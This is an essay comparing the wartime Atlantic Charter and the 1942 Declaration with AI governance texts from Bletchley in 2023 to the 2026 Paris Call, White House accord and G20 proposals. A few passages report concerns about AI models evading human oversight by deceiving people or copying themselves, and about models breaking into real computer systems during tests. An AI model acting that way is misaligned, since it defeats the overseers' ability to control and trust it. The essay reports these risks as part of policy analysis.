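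Comparing race with religion is more revealing because the two projects started together. In December 1962 the General Assembly asked for a declaration and a convention on racial discrimination, and for the same pair on religious intolerance. Governments finished both texts on race within three years, helped by the newly independent African and Asian states, for whom the issue was a priority. On religion, they disagreed about the right to change one's faith and about protection for atheists. They did not agree on a declaration until 1981 and have never completed the convention. The UN used the same procedure for both subjects, so the procedure cannot explain the different outcomes. Differences in political support and in the difficulty of the subject explain them better.

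The founding of the UN, the space treaty and the torture convention all followed declarations, but the declarations on forests and religion were followed by many years without a treaty. A study that starts from famous institutions and works backwards will miss such failures and will always find declarations that seem to have worked. To estimate how often declarations work, a study would have to start with all of them, including the forgotten ones, and trace what happened after each.

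Such a list would be hard to compile. Governments register their treaties with the UN, but nonbinding texts have no equivalent register. To study American ones, Bradley and colleagues had to build the first databases and send freedom-of-information requests to more than 20 federal agencies. They collected over 3,000 documents, covering only the last three decades.

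## What have governments promised in AI declarations since 2023?

The AI declarations of the past three years are few enough to follow one by one, and some of their promises came to nothing. Governments issued the best known declarations at a series of summits, where they promised mostly to keep meeting and to study the risks of AI together. The companies that build the most advanced models made more specific promises. The main binding text is a Council of Europe treaty, and work on it began before the first summit.

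| Text | Endorsed by | Main undertaking | Date or body to report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI and support a research network | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support AI safety institutes and links between them | A third summit, in France |
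| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Before the summit in France |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Pursue six broad priorities and start a UN panel and dialogue | None of its own |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | "Take note" of voluntary initiatives | None |

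### Bletchley: severe risk and a promise to meet again

The governments at Bletchley Park, including those of the United States and China, were most concerned about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They warned that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "issues of control", in which a model does not act as people intended.

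The signatories "affirm" something five times in the text, and these are all statements of opinion. They "resolve" to do something four times:

- to work together through existing international forums,
- to intensify and sustain their cooperation on frontier risks,
- to support an "internationally inclusive network" of scientific research on frontier safety,
- to keep up a global dialogue and continue research.

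Another government could not easily check whether a signatory had done any of the four. The signatories also agreed to build "respective risk-based policies" but recognised that their approaches might differ, so a country could do very little and still be consistent with the text. The UK government notes that New Zealand "joined the commitment" in October 2024, but it is unclear what this required New Zealand to do.

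Two statements by the British chair at Bletchley, separate from the declaration that everyone endorsed, had more to do with what came next. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) summarised a discussion about testing models among ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies. China was not part of this group. In the other statement, Britain announced that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science.

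### Seoul: the one deadline governments set themselves

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had discussed safety testing at Bletchley, issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", which puts safety alongside the other two aims rather than ahead of them.

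Ministers from a larger group were more specific about danger in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it helped non-state actors to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit.

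This was the most definite promise governments made at any of the four summits, because it included both a product and a date. It was still only a plan and an ambition. The statement governments issued in Paris nine months later contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

Official publicity made some of the Seoul promises sound firmer than they were. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) said that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards, but in the ministerial statement, ministers "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse, including by working with companies. The press release also noted that China took part in Seoul in person, but China is not among the 27 countries in the statement.

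### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, wider aims

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French government called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". The six priorities in the joint statement were access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control.

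The Paris statement did report some concrete steps on its wider aims. Nine countries founded a platform to support AI in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. On risk, they promised only to "keep addressing" threats to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. A footnote in the statement, whose full title is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

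The list of signatories published that day showed 58 countries because it counted Estonia twice. Cambodia signed later, bringing the actual total to 58. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain were notable absences. In his summit speech, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign in Paris either.

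A year later, nearly all the earlier endorsers returned. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. Of the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

The New Delhi Declaration gave its signatories very little to object to. It has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. The signatories "take note" of something six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. They recognised the importance of "security in AI systems", but the word "safety" does not appear. They set no deadline and named no body to follow up. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

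The Paris statement and the New Delhi text both committed governments to little, yet the United States refused the first and accepted the second, so weak commitments alone don't explain what governments sign. One difference is that the Paris signatories backed new UN bodies on AI, while the New Delhi text leaves these out and includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". That probably made it easier for the United States to accept.

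### AI safety institutes and their network

The Bletchley Declaration contains no call for AI safety institutes. Its closest phrase is "developing relevant public sector capability". Britain had set up a task force on advanced models earlier in 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a week before the summit that it would become an institute. The United States announced its own at the summit, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). The summit gave both governments a reason to have something to announce, but the institutes did not result from the declaration's text.

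By May 2024 Japan and Singapore had institutes too. The Seoul Declaration accordingly supports "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand them.

The network connecting the institutes more plausibly came from a declaration. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), annexed to the leaders' text, the ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They said this "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. A British press release, reposted by India Education Diary as *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, presented this ambition as an agreement that "has committed nations" to launch the network.

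In this case the governments did what they had promised in the press release. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. Its founding members were nine countries and the EU. Kenya joined although it had not endorsed the annex. Germany and Italy had endorsed it but were not separate members.

Governments found it harder to secure access to models than to cooperate with each other. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

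The AI safety institutes still operate, although the summits no longer focus on safety and some of the institutes have changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Their network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

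### Two scientific panels

Bengio's group published an interim version of its report just before the Seoul summit. Ministers there looked forward to the final version "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". It was published as the *International AI Safety Report* on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before that summit. About 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The report summarises evidence about what advanced models can do and what could go wrong, but does not recommend policies. A second edition followed in February 2026.

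The report came out of the Bletchley summit, and it fits the declaration's promise to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks. It also met the date ministers had mentioned in Seoul, unlike the plan for thresholds. But governments have used it less in their declarations than its origins would suggest. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions it, even though an edition appeared only days before each summit.

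The UN's scientific panel grew out of an advisory body on AI that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley. The advisory body later proposed the panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments accepted these ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding UN text of September 2024. When the signatories in Paris "reaffirmed their commitment" to start the panel and the dialogue, they were therefore repeating a promise they had made at the UN.

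In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence on AI each year. Governments and others meet at the Global Dialogue to discuss that evidence, and the Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or inspect anyone, and the panel does not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition, the same month the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

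### The companies' safety frameworks

At Seoul, 16 companies made promises of their own, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The list in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, along with Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit. In it, the company would:

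- set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable,
- explain how it would keep risks below them,
- say what it would do if a model reached one.

The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. This promise is stronger than any that governments made in the summit declarations. Its main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

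Six companies had already published outlines of their safety policies for the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first fuller protocols to September 2023, two months before the summit, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The Seoul commitments added a common outline and a deadline, and the deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released frameworks in the eight days before the Paris summit ended. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed the commitments, but METR counted only 12 with published policies. At least eight had therefore missed the deadline, and no body was responsible for pursuing them.

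Lawmakers have since made part of the practice compulsory. A California law from September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for a safety framework from developers of the most advanced models. Both build on what companies were already doing, and it is difficult to tell how much the Seoul summit influenced either.

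### A binding exception: the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit began, and opened it for signature that September. Britain, the United States, Israel and the EU were among those that signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed on the second day of the Paris summit.

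States that become parties must make sure that the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. More specifically, they must:

- have ways of identifying, assessing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to these values,
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban,
- give people affected by significant AI decisions enough information to challenge them, and a way to complain,
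- report on what they have done within two years of joining, and regularly after that, to a conference of all the parties.

The last duty is something that none of the summit declarations contains. The parties must also set up domestic oversight of how they comply.

The convention has large exemptions. Governments must address the risks from private companies that are not acting for the state, but they may do this either by applying the convention's detailed duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though these activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer training a dangerous, unreleased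 model might therefore fall largely outside the convention, although this is one of the cases that most worried governments at Bletchley.

A state that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members, before it takes effect, and it did not get them in its first year.

The Council of Europe's AI convention began separately from the summit declarations. In 2019, a Council of Europe committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, and formal negotiations started in 2022. The leaders in Seoul and the signatories in Paris both acknowledged this work as an existing effort alongside their own. The convention also differs in subject, since its negotiators were mainly concerned with how AI affects people's rights rather than with the severe risks discussed at Bletchley.

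### Four initiatives in the autumn of 2026

Between late September and the end of November 2026, political leaders produced two new texts and two proposals for larger ones. Severe risk was prominent again, partly because AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The signatories agreed that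 it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now they are voluntary, though Trump called the accord morally binding.

The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the companies on 3 December and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

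- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These are the nearest deadlines in any of the texts, and an outsider could check some of them. But auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and under the accord they report to the company's own board. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards but only "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

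On 9 November France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the 2025 Paris statement. Six governments signed it. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) lists them as Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

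President Emmanuel Macron had said that participants in the Paris talks supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The signatories of the Paris Call promised outside testing only "where appropriate". They also promised shared alerts and ways to shut models down, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

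OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, did not join the Paris Call.

Guterres went further on 23 November, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet that timetable.

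A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human intervention, incident reporting, independent safety checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The day before, the heads of the AI Security Institute, which Britain had announced in time for the first summit, had given him an argument for a new agreement. They wrote to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

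Burnham wants the international agreement to come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This gives the agreement more weight in British policy, but a failure at the G20 could then delay AI rules in Britain.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which the Paris Call lacked. Their membership is the main reason to use the G20 and also the main difficulty. Burnham raised the idea of global AI rules at the UN in September, and *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump rejected them. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, also lists Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but it did not require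 them to accept independent checks on their companies.

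## How far does the comparison between 1941–42 and the AI declarations hold?

The Atlantic Charter and the 1942 Declaration are different precedents, so any comparison with AI declarations depends on which one is meant. Roosevelt and Churchill published the Charter as a statement of principles and asked nobody to sign it. The 1942 Declaration was a short set of promises followed by a list of signatories. The Bletchley Declaration looks much more like the Charter.

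The table below also includes the Paris Call of November 2026, a later AI text that shares some features with the 1942 Declaration. Early press reports listed six governments and ten companies among its signatories, but Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The three governments missing from the early reports are Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

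### Eight features of four texts

| Feature | Atlantic Charter | 1942 Declaration | Bletchley Declaration | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operative pledges | Two promises to try | Full resources, cooperation, no separate peace | Four resolutions to cooperate, talk and do research | Disclose risks, publish test results, be able to shut models down |
| Later adherence | No clause | Open to nations helping in the war | No clause, though New Zealand joined | No clause |
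| Benefit tied to signing | None | None until 1945, then an invitation to San Francisco | None | None |
| Sponsor | The United States and Britain | The United States, the main supplier of arms | Britain, as host | France, as host |
| When the promise falls due | No date | At once, for the length of the war | Another meeting in 2024 | No date |
| Rivals among the signatories | No hostile powers | The Soviet Union and the Western allies | The United States and China | Neither the United States nor China |
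| Role of companies | None | None | They attended but did not endorse the text | Nine signed |
| Checking compliance | None | None, but a separate peace would have been public | None | Outside evaluation of models "where appropriate" |

The 1942 Declaration was not very demanding, since its signatories never defined "full resources" and assigned nobody to check compliance. It was usable mainly because it was clear who had promised. In the text printed by the Department of State Bulletin, both pledges begin with "Each Government". The governments at Bletchley wrote "we" almost throughout, and about companies they wrote only that they "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent.

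The two lists of names also differ. The names under the 1942 Declaration are signatures, and the Canadian and Indian representatives took some care over theirs. The UK government introduces the Bletchley names with the words "The countries represented were", and the list partly reflects Britain's choice of whom to invite.

This would matter if a government ever wanted to use an AI declaration as the three leaders at Yalta used the 1942 one. Signing the 1942 Declaration brought governments no benefit until the great powers attached one three years later. Somebody could do the same with an AI text, so the empty cells in the table's third row may not stay empty. But while there was only one list to use in 1945, the organiser would now have to choose among several: 28 countries from Bletchley, ten from the leaders' meeting at Seoul, 90 from New Delhi and nine from the Paris Call, with the EU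 on the first three.

Britain is a weaker sponsor than the United States was in 1942. Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to a Politico report relayed in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roosevelt's government was not a neutral broker, since it made the weapons, decided who received them, and kept the list of signatories. Britain can still offer the expertise of its AI Security Institute, one of the few public bodies that can test advanced models. Burnham has opened that expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

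The scale is still very different. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, compares the £100 million over two years that Britain first gave its institute with industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. Britain also cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a model at home. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on safeguards through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China.

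### What Bletchley shares with the Charter

The Atlantic Charter and the Bletchley Declaration both came out of short meetings whose hosts wanted something to publish, and in both cases governments agreed on wording that each could interpret for itself. When the Soviet Union accepted the Charter's principles in September 1941, Maisky added that their application would have to suit the circumstances of particular countries. The Bletchley Declaration includes a similar reservation in its text, where the signatories recognise that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances".

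Bletchley's signatories looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did. The Charter provided for no further meeting, and the London meeting in September 1941, where other governments adhered to it, was improvised. This difference favours Bletchley, because regular meetings gave the Helsinki process much of its force, although the later AI summits drifted away from the subject of the first.

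The Charter gave outsiders a stronger argument than the Bletchley Declaration does. It named "all peoples" as holders of a right, so Azikiwe and the African National Congress could write to governments as people who had been promised something. Nobody can use the Bletchley Declaration this way, because its firmest sentence about responsibility places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of unusually powerful systems without specifying to whom they owe it. A company could agree with that sentence without accepting that it owes a campaigner anything.

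### Does any AI text resemble the 1942 Declaration?

The wording of the Paris Call comes close to that of the 1941–42 documents. It lists separate commitments for "policy makers" and "developers of frontier models", so a reader can usually tell who is supposed to do what. Developers commit to disclosing capabilities, limits and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which an outsider could check.

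The Paris Call is weakest where it would demand the most of its signatories. They commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise, and many authorities have not set any. They "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Roosevelt put off the Supreme War Council in much the same way in December 1941. The more serious problem is that neither the United States nor China signed, and the 1942 Declaration would have been of little value without the United States and the Soviet Union.

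The White House accord of September 2026 has the strong sponsor and early deadlines that the Paris Call lacks, but it involves only one government, so its signatories could not serve as the founding members of an international body. The promises companies made at Seoul in 2024 combined a definite task with a date. The signatories included companies from both the United States and China, and others joined later. These promises may be the closest match in form to the 1942 Declaration, although companies made them rather than governments.

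Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, has the American sponsorship and practical benefits of membership that AI safety declarations lack. Wilkinson and colleagues describe it as a coalition built on "shared interests" in secure supply and economic advantage, and cite the writer Anton Leicht's view that such a coalition may eventually prove stronger than one built on values. But China is outside the partnership, which exists partly to reduce dependence on it. Having a rival outside the coalition makes Pax Silica resemble the wartime alliance quite closely, but also makes it of little help to anyone who wants the United States and China to limit dangerous AI together.

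### The New Atlantic Charter and the Atlantic Declaration

British and American leaders have twice invoked the Charter in recent years. On 10 June 2021, President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Boris Johnson issued a New Atlantic Charter, which also has eight points. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), American officials said that eighty years had passed since the last one and it was "about time that it gets refreshed".

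The 2021 text does not mention AI. Biden and Johnson promised to "embrace the promise and manage the peril of emerging technologies" and to protect their "innovative edge" in science and technology, according to Biden's *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Boris Johnson* (2021). They also promised to work with partners who shared their democratic values and to counter those who sought to undermine their alliances.

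Johnson's office said the 1941 Charter had influenced the postwar world more than any other agreement, and credited it with "leading directly to the creation of the U.N. and NATO", in a statement quoted by NBC News' *Biden, Johnson sign new Atlantic Charter on trade, defense amid Covid recovery*. The word "directly" is hard to defend. Roosevelt had removed the promise of an international organisation from the Charter's draft, and the Western powers founded NATO in 1949 because their wartime alliance with Moscow had broken down.

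The Institute for Government, another London think tank, was more measured. It accepted that the new text was easy to dismiss as rhetoric, that Biden and Johnson hardly had the stature of their predecessors, and that the pandemic was not a clash of values like the Second World War. But it thought the text had a "hard kernel", which concerned the contest between democratic and authoritarian states.

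Two years later the connection with AI became explicit. The Biden administration's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), issued on 8 June, traced the two governments' partnership back to "the signing of the Atlantic Charter in 1941", though neither Roosevelt nor Churchill had signed it. In the same document, the United States welcomed British plans for the first global summit on AI safety, later held at Bletchley Park, and promised to attend "at a high level".

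The documents connect the Charter to Bletchley, but only weakly. Britain and the United States cited the Charter as an early success of their partnership, not as a method for building institutions. The Atlantic Declaration also lists China among the "authoritarian states" posing new challenges to international stability, yet less than five months later both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China. The summit therefore departed from the idea of an alliance of democracies, the part of the Charter's legacy they had just been celebrating.

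The Atlantic Declaration is more practical than either charter. Senior officials would meet twice a year to advance its action plan, and the governments promised an investors' council within twelve months. On AI, however, they promised only to "accelerate" their cooperation and keep exploring ways to evaluate and monitor risks. As in 1941, the two governments were most specific where their officials already had programmes under way.

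### Was Bletchley a first step?

Before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that neither the meeting nor the new British institute would produce an international regulatory framework, but said both could be important first steps. In a statement to Parliament, the British government called the declaration a landmark and listed the institute and Bengio's scientific report among the summit's results. Fortune (2023) found little in the text "in the way of firm commitments", but said this was to be expected from a compromise among rivals and the first declaration of its kind.

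Calling the AI declarations a first step leaves open what they lead to. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected some AI commitments to become binding law eventually and others to stay voluntary. That is probably right, but it is compatible with almost any outcome.

The most developed proposals are for a framework convention, a treaty that settles aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar design in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), for the Canadian think tank CIGI. The Council of Europe has also used the form, though mainly to protect people's rights. Like a declaration, a framework convention begins with principles, but its parties also accept a binding procedure for adding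 to them.

Critics of the summits have grown more confident since 2023. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation appeared to have waned. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn of "fragmentation", in which regimes led by the G7 and by China split technical standards between them, and of "hollowness" in new mechanisms like the UN's scientific panel. Wilkinson and colleagues go furthest. They think the main powers' interests conflict too much for better-designed summits or clearer principles to help, and that recent efforts risk "documenting this reality, instead of shaping it".

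Three years without a treaty is inconclusive, since the UN's declaration on torture took nine years to produce a convention. The changes in what governments declared are more revealing. In the little over 26 months between the Atlantic Charter and the Moscow Declaration, governments went from a vague phrase about a system of general security to a joint statement that they needed an international organisation. Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the text agreed at New Delhi a little over 27 months later does not contain the word "safety". Nobody looking only at the summit texts up to February 2026 would have called Bletchley the beginning of a treaty, though the Paris Call and Burnham's plan have since returned to the dangers.

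Bletchley's defenders can fairly reply that the texts are a poor guide to what governments did. Governments kept the network of institutes and the scientific reports going while the summits turned to other matters, much as Allied officials did much of their planning in 1942 without any new declaration. But this supports only the claim that Bletchley was the first step towards shared technical work, which is a smaller achievement than the first step towards common rules.

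Some critics also suspect that declarations take the place of regulation. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that a company or country with stricter standards falls behind its rivals, so that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them". Britain is the critics' clearest example. Business Quarter reports that its government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law while members of Parliament press for stronger oversight at home.

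Voluntary promises and binding law can develop at the same time. In February 1942, seven weeks after the Declaration, Britain accepted a binding duty in the Lend-Lease agreement to negotiate on trade. In AI, California and the EU have written rules on safety frameworks while companies were making voluntary promises. Even Britain is legislating on related subjects, with a cyber security bill that will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But the critics are right that waiting for an international agreement can become an excuse for delay at home.

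### Common enemies and competitors

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the governments of 1942 had a common enemy, whereas the leading AI powers are competing with each other. Wilkinson and colleagues explain why this competition makes agreement hard. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models and training methods. Each fears that the other will be first to build a system that gives it a decisive strategic advantage.

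One reply is that dangerous AI is itself a common enemy. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio told a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that countries should cooperate against catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. The reply works for misuse by terrorists and for loss of control, because either could hurt Americans and Chinese alike. It works less well for the concentration of power, where each government probably fears the other most.

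Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested at the same meeting that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would resemble the full-resources pledge of 1942, which required little of the United States beyond what Congress had already approved. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they would give up very little.

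Another reply is that competitors can agree to limit their competition. Wolf (2026), in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, argues that a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China would make everyone feel more secure. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point to the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Fauchet also cites nuclear weapons, noting that no country has used one in war since 1945.

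These are good answers to the claim that rivals never cooperate, but they don't support the comparison with 1942. The nuclear agreements were bargains between adversaries who wanted to restrain each other, and the more ambitious ones depended on inspectors or satellites. For anyone who finds this reply convincing, arms control treaties are more useful to study than the 1942 Declaration.

The best defense of the 1942 comparison is that the wartime allies did not all have the same enemies either. The Soviet Union was at peace with Japan, so the drafters limited each government's pledge to the Axis countries it was fighting. An AI agreement could similarly hold each government responsible for the companies on its own territory and for dangers it already recognizes. The allies were also rivals in many ways. Churchill and Roosevelt disagreed about trade, and Stalin wanted half of Poland.

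Still, this reply only reduces the difference between the two cases. If an ally had left the war in 1942, everybody would have known within days, whereas a government that let a company secretly train a forbidden model might gain a great deal before anyone noticed.

Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, made a blunter objection in 2023. She wrote to Sunak that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. A writer in the South China Morning Post conceded that this might well be true, but thought Britain was right to invite China because it was second only to the United States in AI. China's inclusion was rather half-hearted, since its officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Truss's worry also mattered less at Bletchley because the declaration contained very little that China could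 break.

### Companies, crises and the choice of precedent

In 1942 governments could pledge their countries' resources because they controlled the armies and directed war production. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies now make most of the important decisions about advanced AI outside China's state-directed laboratories, and that regulators often depend on those companies for information. A government that makes a pledge without the companies might therefore promise something it cannot deliver.

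Letting companies sign, as France did, partly answers this objection. Some of their leaders are also asking for rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council meeting that common standards were needed for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Fauchet reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. A company's signature is less secure than a government's in one respect, because new companies that never signed can appear. Governments would still have to make the promises apply to them.

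Another objection is that Roosevelt and Churchill wrote the Charter during a world war, after the League had visibly failed, whereas the governments at Bletchley were trying to act before a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. Their examples include the nuclear safety agreements that followed the 1986 Chernobyl explosion and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. On this view, the UN is another example, and Bletchley has more in common with the prewar plans that governments ignored.

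Their own recommendations contain the best reply. They want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts, with agreed red lines, for quick use in a crisis, and they want safety institutes to have formal emergency powers. An early declaration might help with this preparation by settling some of the wording and identifying the people who would have to work together.

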